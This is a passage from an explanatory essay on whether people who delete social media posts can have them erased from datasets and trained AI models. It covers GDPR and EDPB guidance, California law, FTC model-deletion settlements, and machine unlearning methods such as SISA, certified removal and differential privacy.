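However, far fewer people send erasure requests than delete posts. Most of the organizations in the EDPB's review had received no requests in the previous two years. The law does not treat every deletion as a request to every archive. If it did, the combined effect would be a strong reason for refusal. A controller should have to show that it faces many requests before it refuses one because of their combined effect.

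### Three collections under the test

The test gives quite different results for a university's hate-speech dataset, a volunteer's torrent of Reddit posts and a company's moderation records.

Suppose a European university has a hate-speech dataset of 100,000 labeled tweets. It has ethics approval and a published paper, so it can probably claim to be doing research. If the author of one deleted tweet objects and asks for erasure, the university should usually agree, because the tweet is only 0.001% of the data. It should remove the tweet from the working files and the public download, then tell the teams it gave the dataset to. It would have a better case for refusing if the tweet were one of only a dozen examples of a rare kind of abuse. Even then, it should first consider removing identifying details or restricting access to the tweet.

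A volunteer in Germany who shares old Pushshift files of Reddit posts by torrent, with anyone who wants them, would struggle to claim the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held, under the previous law, that this exemption did not cover publishing people's data to the whole internet. The research exemption would also be hard to claim, because the volunteer has no research plan, ethical review or limits on access. Public-interest archiving is no easier to claim, because the GDPR associates it with bodies that have a legal duty to preserve records. Freedom of information might protect some posts, such as those by politicians, but probably not a private person's comment about drinking.

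The volunteer should therefore erase the comment on request. This requires a new torrent, because editing the files changes the code that identifies them. Anyone still sharing the old torrent is responsible for their own copy. A volunteer in the United States might not have to comply. The GDPR applies to people outside the EU mainly if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there, and sharing a file of old posts may not count as either.

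**A company's moderation dataset.** A company keeps posts that its moderators removed and uses them to train a classifier. This looks more like the retailer's marketing analysis than the start-up's study, unless the company also publishes its results and opens its methods to criticism. The company can still argue that protecting other users outweighs an author's objection. That argument is convincing for records of a user who keeps making new accounts to threaten someone, but weak for one rude comment among millions. The company can't easily claim that it is unable to identify the author, because it runs the accounts. What happens to a classifier already trained on an erased comment is a separate legal question.

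### How organizations handle erasure in practice

In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organizations respond to erasure requests, and the EDPB published the combined results in February 2026. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 replied. More than half of the respondents were public bodies, and many answered voluntarily. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often archives comply, but they show where erasure tends to go wrong.

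About two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. More than a dozen reported problems with the exceptions, which some controllers applied without considering the individual request. A university that refused every request because it does research would make the same mistake.

Some controllers also thought it was enough to let people close their accounts, although they kept the personal data in their internal systems. The EDPB distinguishes closing an account from erasing data, so a platform that removes someone's profile may still have to erase their old posts when asked.

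Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for them and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup may be unwise, since an organization needs it intact after an attack. But the organization should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the old data. Otherwise, a research team that deleted a comment and later lost its server could restore the comment from a backup.

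Sant and colleagues want clearer rules on how long an erased record may remain in an unused backup. They suggest short retention periods, lists that stop erased records from returning, and destroying the encryption key where this would make the data unreadable. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", but the EDPB has not yet explained what that means for backups.

Controllers also commonly anonymized data instead of deleting it, often to keep it for statistics. This is acceptable if nobody can identify the person any longer, but several authorities found that organizations had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. It is easy to make the same mistake with posts, since replacing a username with "[deleted]" leaves any identifying details in the text. A count of comments that mentioned insomnia would be anonymous and would be enough for many studies.

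### California's narrower right

The California Consumer Privacy Act also gives people a right to deletion, but a much narrower one. The Act applies to for-profit businesses that are large enough or trade heavily in personal information, so it normally wouldn't cover the university or the volunteer. The right is also limited to information that a business collected from the person making the request. A company that copied a comment from a forum can argue that the right doesn't apply because it collected the comment from the forum, not from the person who wrote it.

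The law also excludes "publicly available" information, which includes anything a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. A Californian could therefore ask a platform to delete their private messages and location history, but might have no legal right to make an AI company delete a copy of their public comment. Posts limited to a specific audience, such as a closed group, are better protected.

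As in Europe, the wording leaves unclear whether a public post still counts as public after its author takes it down. The definition refers to information that "is" available to the public, so the author could argue that a deleted post no longer qualifies. The business could reply that the author did make it public. If the post still counts as public, Californians would lose the right to erasure altogether, whereas Europeans can still demand it.

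Where the Californian right applies, it is stronger in that a business can refuse deletion for the sake of research only if the person gave informed consent to that research, among other conditions. The author of a scraped comment has usually never heard of the study, and so has not given that consent.

California has two other deletion laws, but neither fully covers public posts. The Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026, but they too can keep publicly available information. The other law requires many websites and apps to let registered users under 18 remove what they posted or ask for its removal, but it does not cover copies that other people have posted.

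## Erasure law for trained models

The EU's right to erasure covers only personal data, so it applies to a trained model only if the weights contain personal data. In that case, a person whose post was deleted can ask the developer to remove it from the model as well as from the training files. Otherwise, the request covers the files and perhaps what a chatbot writes about that person. The GDPR doesn't mention weights, so regulators have had to apply its general definition of personal data.

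### Hamburg's argument that weights contain no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that a language model stores no personal data. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that capture how tokens relate to each other, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". HmbBfDI considered that the tokens and the links between them contain information about language but not about Mia Müller. By contrast, an IP address or a vehicle identification number leads to a particular device or car, and through it to a person.

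Researchers had already extracted training data, including personal details, from models. HmbBfDI replied that under EU case law, ways of identifying people do not count if they are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and that extraction attacks might be both. One team had spent only about $200 on queries, but that figure excluded its time and expertise, and the nine terabytes of text it needed to check the results.

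The argument about tokens would also apply to a text file, which stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers that mean nothing alone. The important question is whether someone can get the information back, and researchers have recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from a Llama model's weights. The argument about effort is better, since most posts probably can't be extracted. But people looking for their own posts already know what they wrote, so they don't need nine terabytes of text for comparison.

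In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) held that someone could ask a company to correct or erase a chatbot's answer about them, but not to change the model. It seems to have since abandoned this position. Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, reports that it expressly did so at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's AI training. That would fit its later warning to Meta's users that training data enters the model irrevocably. Germany's federal authority also disagreed with the 2024 view. BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

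### The test in Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the Irish regulator, the DPC, asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it does not always. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, so regulators have to examine each model.

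A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts personal data about them from the model directly
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

The likelihood doesn't have to be zero, but it must be "insignificant", taking into account every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should consider people who have the weights as well as those who can only send queries. An output filter may therefore help against people who send queries, but not against people who have the weights. A model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

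The developer has to provide the evidence. If its documentation doesn't show that it took effective measures, the regulator can find that the developer has failed to meet its duty of accountability. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test.

This approach makes sense for someone who has deleted a long post about a divorce. If a model can reproduce the post and its details identify the author, the weights contain personal data, and the right to erasure can apply to them. A classifier that outputs only a score is much less likely to contain personal data. However, the EDPB's list of attacks to test includes membership inference, which also works on classifiers, so developers of safety classifiers can't rely only on the fact that their models don't write text.

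### Anonymous for one person but not for another

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), whether data is anonymous depends on who has it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this to a recent Court of Justice ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same dataset can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October.

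An organization can show that data is anonymous by checking that nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to another dataset, or infer something specific and meaningful about a person. Inference matters most for AI models because a user can prompt a model with known details to obtain new ones. Data that fails a check may still be anonymous, but the organization has to examine it further.

An inference about a person counts only if it depends on that person's own data. Let *D* be the training data, *D*′ the same data without the person's posts, and *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D*′) the models trained on each. A conclusion about the person comes from their posts if only *A*(*D*) supports it, and from general patterns if both models do. Researchers define a post's influence on a model with much the same comparison. A model might suggest that people with insomnia often drink too much, but it would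 do so without the invented comment about three weeks without sleep. For an inference to count, the comment would have to add something about its author in particular.

Working out that someone's data was in a dataset can be such an inference. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex was in the original data, and so belongs to a rowing club. Working out that someone's post was in a dataset from r/SuicideWatch would be the same kind of inference.

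The inference also has to be reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently. The EDPB describes a method that estimates every employee's salary but gets only one right, with no way to tell which. That doesn't count as identification. A membership test that is usually wrong when it flags a post probably wouldn't count either. But outside knowledge can make the same test reliable, so a safety classifier could be anonymous for a stranger and personal data for someone who knows which archive its developer used.

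Developers who publish their weights must consider a wide range of recipients. The EDPB's list includes friends, colleagues and neighbors, who may know enough to recognize someone. For the invented comment, the sister is an obvious example. A license that forbids extraction isn't enough, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contract as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification easier, which weakens Hamburg's argument about effort. A model that is anonymous today may not stay anonymous, and the EDPB advises organizations to recheck periodically.

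If a dataset anonymizes most people but not all, the EDPB would treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless its holder handles the parts separately. Nobody can split a model's weights that way, so one extractable post could bring the entire model under the GDPR. Even then, most people in the training data might have no right to demand a change to the weights, because Article 17 lets people request erasure only of data about themselves, and the model may retain nothing that identifies them.

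| Position | Language model that can reproduce a post | Classifier that outputs only a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HmbBfDI, 2024 | Erasure can cover the output but not the weights | By the same reasoning, erasure can't cover the weights |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Erasure can reach the weights if the post identifies someone | Anonymous if the developer shows that extraction and inference are very unlikely |
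| Draft Guidelines 02/2026 | Personal data for anyone who could realistically obtain the post and identify its author | May be anonymous for some holders and personal for others |

### Draft rules on scraping for generative AI

Collecting posts and training on them involves personal data even if the weights contain none, so a developer needs a legal basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another July 2026 draft, largely rule out consent, because a scraper has no contact with most of the people whose posts it collects. That usually leaves "legitimate interests". To rely on this basis, the developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and pass the balancing test by showing that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own.

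The test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when they posted. Many site owners use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. The EDPB thinks users can expect developers to train on their posts if the platform allows scraping and tells them so, but not if it blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) and states that it doesn't allow AI training. The lack of a robots.txt file doesn't count as consent from a site's users. The draft also tells developers to leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping.

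This protects people according to the site they chose, which is a rough measure of what they wanted. The person who wrote the invented comment may never have heard of robots.txt. Deleting the comment is much better evidence of that person's wishes, but the draft doesn't discuss how a deletion affects expectations. It also states in passing that people rarely delete information published on the internet, which doesn't fit what Reagle found on Reddit.

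In paragraph 60, the EDPB says that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. It lists this among the consequences for the people whose data developers scrape, so the difficulty of deletion weighs against the developer in the balancing test, even though a developer might quote it when refusing an erasure request. It also gives developers more reason to prevent mistakes that would be hard to undo.

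The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 suggests several ways to help people exercise their rights before training. A developer can keep an opt-out list, on which people register the details that identify them on a particular site, even before scraping begins. It can also wait for a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and using it. Waiting could let the developer catch many deletions, but only if it checks the posts again. An opt-out list requires more of a post's author, who has to know which developers are scraping the site and give each of them a username, possibly one chosen to stay anonymous.

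Other measures apply after a person complains. The EDPB suggests in the opinion that developers could accept erasure requests even if none of Article 17's grounds applies. They could also let people report that a model has memorized their data and describe the circumstances in which the model produced it, so it helps to save any prompt that makes the model produce a deleted post. These safeguards are voluntary and can help a developer pass the balancing test, but an author can't insist on them in every case.

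### What the scraping draft leaves out

The scraping draft covers only private organizations that scrape data from outside sources, or reuse scraped data, to train generative AI. It excludes scraping by universities, platforms' use of their own users' posts, and dataset collection by data brokers who supply others and don't intend to train models themselves. The GDPR can still apply in all these cases, but the draft's guidance does not.

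A classifier that labels posts "at risk" or "not at risk" isn't generative, so the draft doesn't cover it either. It is less clear whether the draft covers a safety classifier built on a language model, such as ShieldGemma, which can generate text but is used to produce a judgment. It would be odd for a company to have clear instructions about opt-out lists when training a chatbot on a post, but none when training a suicide classifier on the same post. The classifier may pose less risk to the post's author, but the label attached to the post is more sensitive.

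The draft also largely leaves out archives like Arctic Shift, which resemble the brokers it excludes. A company that downloads the archive to train a chatbot is covered and needs its own legal basis. The scraper and the developer are normally each responsible for their own use of the data, so a developer can't pass an erasure request to the archive and leave its own copy untouched. The EDPB also recommends that developers tell people how to contact whoever supplied a dataset, which would help someone who has deleted a post trace the copy to an archive they had never heard of.

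### Whether a model is like a search engine

Scraped posts inevitably include health details and other sensitive data, which the GDPR bans developers from using without a specific exception. Nobody can read billions of posts to find it all. The EDPB proposes to draw on *GC & Others*, a 2019 case about Google in which the Court of Justice held that the ban applies to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Under that ruling, search engines mainly have to check a result when someone asks for its removal.

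An AI developer could receive similar treatment if its processing sufficiently resembles a search engine's, and if it collects sensitive data only incidentally and can't reliably identify it beforehand. It must also take precautions by filtering out what sensitive data it can, deleting any it finds in the dataset immediately, testing the model against extraction, and blocking sensitive output. If someone plausibly argues that their post contains health data, the developer should delete it from the dataset. For the trained model, the draft relies mainly on output filters and treats unlearning as a longer-term possibility.

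Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that the comparison leaves out the reason for the Court's flexibility. A search engine can remove a result for one person, who can verify the removal, whereas a model developer can only filter the output while the data stays in the weights. The blog adds that a filter shouldn't count for much in the balancing test, because it is evidence of the developer's effort rather than of a smaller intrusion.

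A reliable filter on a chatbot is similar to delisting by a search engine. Delisting stops a page from appearing in searches for a person's name, but the page still exists and anyone with the address can open it. A filter likewise leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it reduces the harm if the author's main fear is that a relative will read the post.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A search engine can remove a link from the results for a name, but a model can express the same fact in countless ways, and a filter may miss some of them. Filters also don't work for published weights, because people who download the model can run it without them. Deleted posts raise a further problem. A search engine normally drops a result some time after the page disappears, whereas a model keeps what it learned from a post after the original is gone. The flexibility given to search engines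 is therefore least suited to deleted posts.

The analogy would be easier to accept if developers had to do more than filter the current model's output. They could also be required to remove the post from the training files when its author asks, and to train the next model on the corrected files. Filtering and removal are already included in the draft, and adding the retraining step would make the filter temporary.

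### When a developer trained unlawfully

If a developer had no legal basis for using someone's posts, a data protection authority can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. According to Opinion 28/2024, if partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The authority must consider whether this is proportionate, based on factors such as how serious the breach was, how much personal data was involved, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Destroying a large language model over one comment would almost certainly be disproportionate. Destroying a small classifier trained mainly on unlawfully collected intimate photos would be much easier to justify, since its developer could train a new one at modest cost.

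The effect of unlawful training on later use of a model depends on whether the weights contain personal data. If they do, and the company that trained the model keeps using it, the original breach counts against its claim to a legitimate interest in that use. A different company that adopts the model should check appropriately where the training data came from, and can't ignore a ruling on the breach by a court or regulator. If the model is truly anonymous, the breach doesn't make later use unlawful. Hamburg's 2024 paper went further, concluding that unlawful training never affects another organization's use of a language model.

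The rule for anonymous models could favor developers who unlawfully train classifiers over those who unlawfully train chatbots. A classifier's developer could train on posts it had no right to use, show that nobody can recover them from the model, and keep the benefit. The EDPB's position offers some protection against this, because authorities can still take corrective measures over the original training.

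Training on many deleted posts will have been lawful. If a developer had a valid legal basis for training on a post in March, the author deleting it in May doesn't make that training unlawful. To have the post erased from the model, the author would need one of Article 17's other grounds, such as a successful objection, and the weights would have to contain the post in a form that identifies its author.

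### Model deletion in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models without asking whether the weights contain personal data. The closest case to a deleted post is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. The commission alleged that Everalbum had broken a promise to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, and had misled users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

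In 2022 a settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the commission required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system, along with algorithms developed from them. The reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep a product it made with data it obtained or kept unlawfully, so it may have to delete even a classifier that reveals nothing about its training data.

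This is a stronger remedy than European law offers against an anonymous model, but people can't invoke it themselves. The commission chooses its cases and has to show that a company broke the law, for example through an unfair or deceptive practice. It would have an obvious case against a company that promised to keep deleted chats out of training and then used them, but a harder one against a company that scraped a public post and never promised its author anything. The models in these settlements were also specialized and far cheaper to replace than a large language model.

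California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This resembles the EDPB's test in focusing on what a system can output. A chatbot that can repeat a customer's address would be covered, but a classifier that outputs only a score probably wouldn't be, at least with respect to its training data.

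AB 1008 left the other limits of California's deletion right in place, so it does less for deleted posts than its wording suggests. Someone could use that right if a company trained a model on their private chats and the model could repeat them, but probably not if the company had scraped their public comments from a forum.

### How Ireland has supervised AI training

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) their main data protection regulator in the EU. The DPC does much of its work before a product reaches the market. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss planned products and the DPC recommends changes. The number of these discussions about AI rose significantly between 2021 and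 2025. The report's observations on AI cover the legal basis for using data, the right to object, data minimization and children.

Early advice from regulators makes sense because personal data is so hard to remove after training. Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' posts in June 2024 after talks with the DPC. When it went ahead the following year, people who objected in time could keep their posts out of the training data. No regulator could have achieved this as easily after training. The weakness of this arrangement is that it is voluntary and includes only the regulator and the company, not the people who wrote the posts.

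The DPC has also used its formal powers. In August 2024 it took X to the Irish High Court for using public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using European users' posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September after X made that commitment permanent. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into Grok's training.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to address AI training explicitly, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the European Commission's original proposals. One was a new Article 88c confirming that organizations may rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data. Another would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a controller that had no reasonable means of identifying the person.

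The member states first rejected the training provision in their compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position they agreed on 21 October includes a new article allowing the use of personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. They still decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

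The argument over weights would therefore continue under the same definition. The new article would matter more for claims that training was unlawful. Developers already rely on legitimate interests to train models, but Cornelißen notes that the legal position has been disputed. If the law expressly allowed this reliance, people would find it harder to argue that a developer had no legal basis, and regulators would have fewer occasions to order a dataset or model deleted.

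noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by a privacy campaign group, calls the member states' decision "digital expropriation" of Europeans. A less sweeping criticism concerns timing. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, which discusses the earlier proposal, points out that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has learned from someone's data. That is a real gap for people who delete posts, since many will think of objecting only when they come to regret what they wrote.

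None of this is law yet, because the member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the political camps there far apart in early October. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

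## What machine unlearning can and cannot remove

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been used. If the law requires a developer to erase a post from a model, the simplest method is to delete the post from the training files and train a new model from the start. Retraining a large language model for every request would cost far too much, so researchers look for cheaper ways to get the same result or something close to it.

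### Exact and approximate unlearning

Because training involves chance, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define unlearning by comparing the full range of possible results. If *D* is the training data and *F* the posts to remove, unlearning is exact when

Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) has the same distribution as Train(*D* without *F*)

Exact unlearning is defined by a distribution, which is how likely each possible set of weights is, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a finished model. Two models can have different weights despite learning from the same data, or the same weights despite learning from different data. The evidence has to come from the procedure the developer followed.

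Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be close, within a limit and by a distance measure that the developer chooses. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) accept several such measures in *Position*, as long as the comparison is always with a model retrained without the data.

They also argue that researchers overuse the word "unlearning". Many papers on language models apply it to methods that change what a model says about a subject, without checking whether the model resembles a retrained one. The differences for the invented comment about three weeks without sleep would be as follows.

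| Method | Changes the weights? | Result for the comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact unlearning | Yes | Training without the comment could have produced this model, with the same probability |
| Approximate unlearning | Yes | The model is close to that, within a stated limit |
| Suppression | Yes | The model is less likely to write the comment, but may still be using what it learned from it |
| Refusal training | Yes | The model declines to answer questions about the comment |
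| Output filtering | No | Separate software blocks the comment if the model writes it |

A model retrained without the comment might still correctly complete the comment's sentence about the sister, and exact unlearning would preserve this ability. In that case, a model that never gives that answer is further from the retrained model, even though it may look more thoroughly cleaned.

Yoon and colleagues give a harder example, in which a developer trains a model on worked mathematics problems without the right to use them. Making the model refuse those problems doesn't remove a general method of reasoning that it learned from them. But if a model retrained without the problems could reason equally well, there would be nothing more to remove.

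Suppressing a subject also requires deciding what it includes. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussions of the films. Deleted posts are much clearer targets because the developer can list them. But Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient set of texts to forget can omit other records that contributed the same information, such as a reply that quotes a deleted post.

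The stricter terminology would help people who delete posts, because a company that says it has "unlearned" a post could currently mean any row of the table. A good filter might satisfy someone who only wants to keep a relative from reading the post, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to the company benefiting from it.

### Splitting the training data in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues' own method, SISA (short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), makes exact unlearning cheaper by limiting how much of the system each post can affect. A developer would use it like this:

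1. Split the training data at random into *S* separate parts, or shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Divide each shard into slices, add them to the training one at a time, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To classify a new text, run all the models and take a majority vote.

To remove a comment, the developer finds its shard and slice, restores the copy of that shard's model saved just before training on the slice, and retrains it from there without the comment. The other models never trained on the comment, so they don't need retraining.

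The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A random request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so all *k* requests miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. The expected share of shards that the developer has to retrain is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*

With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of them, ten affect about 40%, and fifty affect about 92%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed advantage lasts only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards. With 20 shards, that limit is 60 requests, which would affect about 95% of the shards.

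Slicing saves less than sharding. If a shard has *R* slices, removing one random record takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of the work of retraining that shard's model, so slicing saves less than a third of the work however many slices there are. The developer also has to store all the saved copies of the model.

The researchers tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. This setup was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on 250,000 shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, full retraining took only 1.36 times as much work for 39 requests. The correct category was also among the system's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often, because each model had seen too few examples of each category.

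Starting from a model already trained on public images reduced this loss. In a test with 100 categories and ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point. But the scheme does not cover the starting model, so if a deleted photo was used to train that model, its influence would remain.

Bourtoule and colleagues considered SISA practical because formal requests are rare. They cite a rate of around one request per million records, based on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten. People delete posts far more often. Users had taken down more than a fifth of the tweets in the Founta dataset, for example. If each of those deletions counted as a request, every one of 20 shards would almost certainly need retraining. SISA therefore works better for answering individual legal requests than for respecting every deletion. A developer with the second aim would do better to collect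 the deletions and retrain once.

The number of shards affected by a deletion request also depends on how the developer splits the data. If one author has 30 posts scattered at random over 20 shards, removing them all would affect about 79% of the shards. Keeping each author's posts together would reduce this to one shard, although other shards might still contain quotations from the posts in other people's replies.

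Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest putting the data of people who are likely to request deletion into small, separate shards, but they warn that this could make a model less fair. If members of a minority are more likely to want their data erased, for instance because the model is unfair to them, putting their data in a small shard may make the model's predictions about them even worse.

*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes SISA as rarely practical for language models because it needs a special training process and far more storage. A developer also has to adopt it before training, so it can't help with an existing model.

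### Models with removable parts

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models, but the removable part is a whole dataset. It starts with a model trained on public web text. Each data owner trains a copy of some of the model's layers on private data while the rest of the model stays fixed, which produces a module called an expert. The finished system contains the public model and all the experts, with a router that selects which of them process each piece of text.

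Each expert has its own row of numbers in the router. The operator can withdraw a dataset without further training by deleting the expert trained on it and that expert's row. No other part of the model was trained on that dataset, so this removes its influence completely.

The researchers tested the design with seven datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, and models with up to 37 billion weights. Adding the experts improved on the public model by a relative 41%, averaged over 31 tasks. The design also beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by 10.1%. A design that allows removal can therefore still perform well, although removing an expert also removes whatever it contributed.

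Training a separate expert module on each platform's data would help when a platform's license to an AI company ends. If Reddit's license ended, for example, the company could remove the Reddit expert the same day. This helps much less when one person deletes one comment, because the company would have to remove the whole Reddit expert or retrain it without the comment. Retraining one expert takes less compute than retraining the entire model, but still a lot.

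The guarantee also depends on the datasets not overlapping. Shi and colleagues designed theirs not to overlap, but the public part comes from Common Crawl. If another website had copied the comment and a crawler had saved that page, the comment could be in the public model, which every version of the system includes.

### Certified removal

For simple models, a developer can calculate roughly how the weights should change without retraining, and prove a limit on what remains. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call a removal ε-certified if, for every set *T* of possible models,

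e^(−ε) ≤ P(model after removal is in *T*) / P(model retrained without the record is in *T*) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, the two probabilities are always equal and the removal is exact. If ε is 0.1, they differ by at most about 11%, and if ε is 1, one can be up to about 2.7 times the other. A small ε therefore limits how well any current or future test could tell the two kinds of model apart.

Their method works on linear classifiers, which give each feature of a text a weight and add up the results. Training such a model means finding the single lowest point of the loss. When a comment drops out of the data, that point moves, and one calculation estimates where it goes:

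*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *H*⁻¹Δ

Δ is the gradient of the loss on the removed comment, measured at the old weights, and *H* describes how the gradient of the loss on all the remaining data changes as the weights change. The update that uses them is called a Newton step.

The estimate is slightly off, and even a tiny error can reveal that the comment was in the training data. Suppose a classifier has a weight for every word, and one username appears only in the deleted comment. A classifier that never saw the comment would give that username a weight of zero. If the weight after removal is 0.001, anyone who inspects the weights can tell that the comment was used. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise during training to hide such errors. Each removal uses up some of this protection, and when none is left the developer has to retrain.

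For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, removing data took 0.07 seconds, while training took 61.5 seconds. A classifier that distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but the noise and other settings lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

Unusual records were harder to remove. Among handwritten 3s and 8s, the researchers found that oddly shaped digits had influenced the weights most and typical ones least. By the same reasoning, removing a long post full of rare words would probably use up more of the protection than removing "thanks for your help". The unusual post is also more likely to identify its author.

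According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), a single Newton step isn't enough to remove even one record from a model with very many features. The noise needed to hide the error would damage the rest of the model, but taking two steps greatly reduces the noise required.

Certified removal doesn't extend easily to large neural networks, because their loss has many low points instead of one. The film-review classifier partly avoided this problem by using RoBERTa, a language model trained on public text, to turn each review into numbers. The certificate covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. If a deleted post was in RoBERTa's training data, this method doesn't remove the post's influence on RoBERTa.

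### Limiting every post's influence from the start

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record before anybody asks for a deletion. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let *A* be the training method. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *T* of possible models,

P(*A*(*D*) is in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*D*′) is in *T*)

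Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's effect on the weights and adding noise.

Whether differential privacy counts as unlearning depends on the definition. Guo and colleagues point out that a differentially private model already satisfies their definition of certified removal, so the developer can leave the weights unchanged when a deletion request arrives. Bourtoule and colleagues reject it as a form of unlearning because the record keeps some influence unless the privacy parameter ε is 0, and at 0 the model couldn't learn anything. A small enough ε should satisfy someone who mainly fears exposure, but someone who has withdrawn permission for any use can reasonably object that the company is still using their post.

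The protection weakens when a post has copies. If a method is private with ε = 0.1 for one record, the guarantee for 64 copies is only ε = 6.4. The ratio of probabilities could then be as high as e^6.4, or about 600, which is a very weak limit. Developers can apply the guarantee per author instead of per post, but this doesn't cover quotations by other people.

Strong privacy can also make a model much less accurate. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, on photographs of house numbers, a fully private network with ε of about 0.1 was right only 22.7% of the time. When they used a private network only to extract features and put a classifier with certified removal on top, accuracy rose to 71.2% for the same overall guarantee.

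### Approximate methods for language models

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the finished model and adjust its weights, without any proof of what remains. The most direct is gradient ascent. Training lowers the loss on a text, so the developer reverses the step to raise it:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + η · ∇*L*(*w*(old), *x*)

Repeated steps make the model worse and worse at predicting the deleted text *x*. But the loss has no upper limit, and the same weights serve other purposes, so the model can lose its ability to write at all. Developers therefore usually train on some of the remaining text at the same time, by minimizing

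−*L*(*w*, deleted text) + λ · *L*(*w*, retained text)

where λ sets how much weight to give to preserving the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the deleted text as an answer that people disliked and trains the model to be less likely to produce it. Lizzo and Heck explain that this slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause. A teacher-student method trains a new copy of the model to imitate the original on retained text and to differ from it on deleted text. Other researchers replace distinctive expressions in a text with generic ones and train the model on the altered version.

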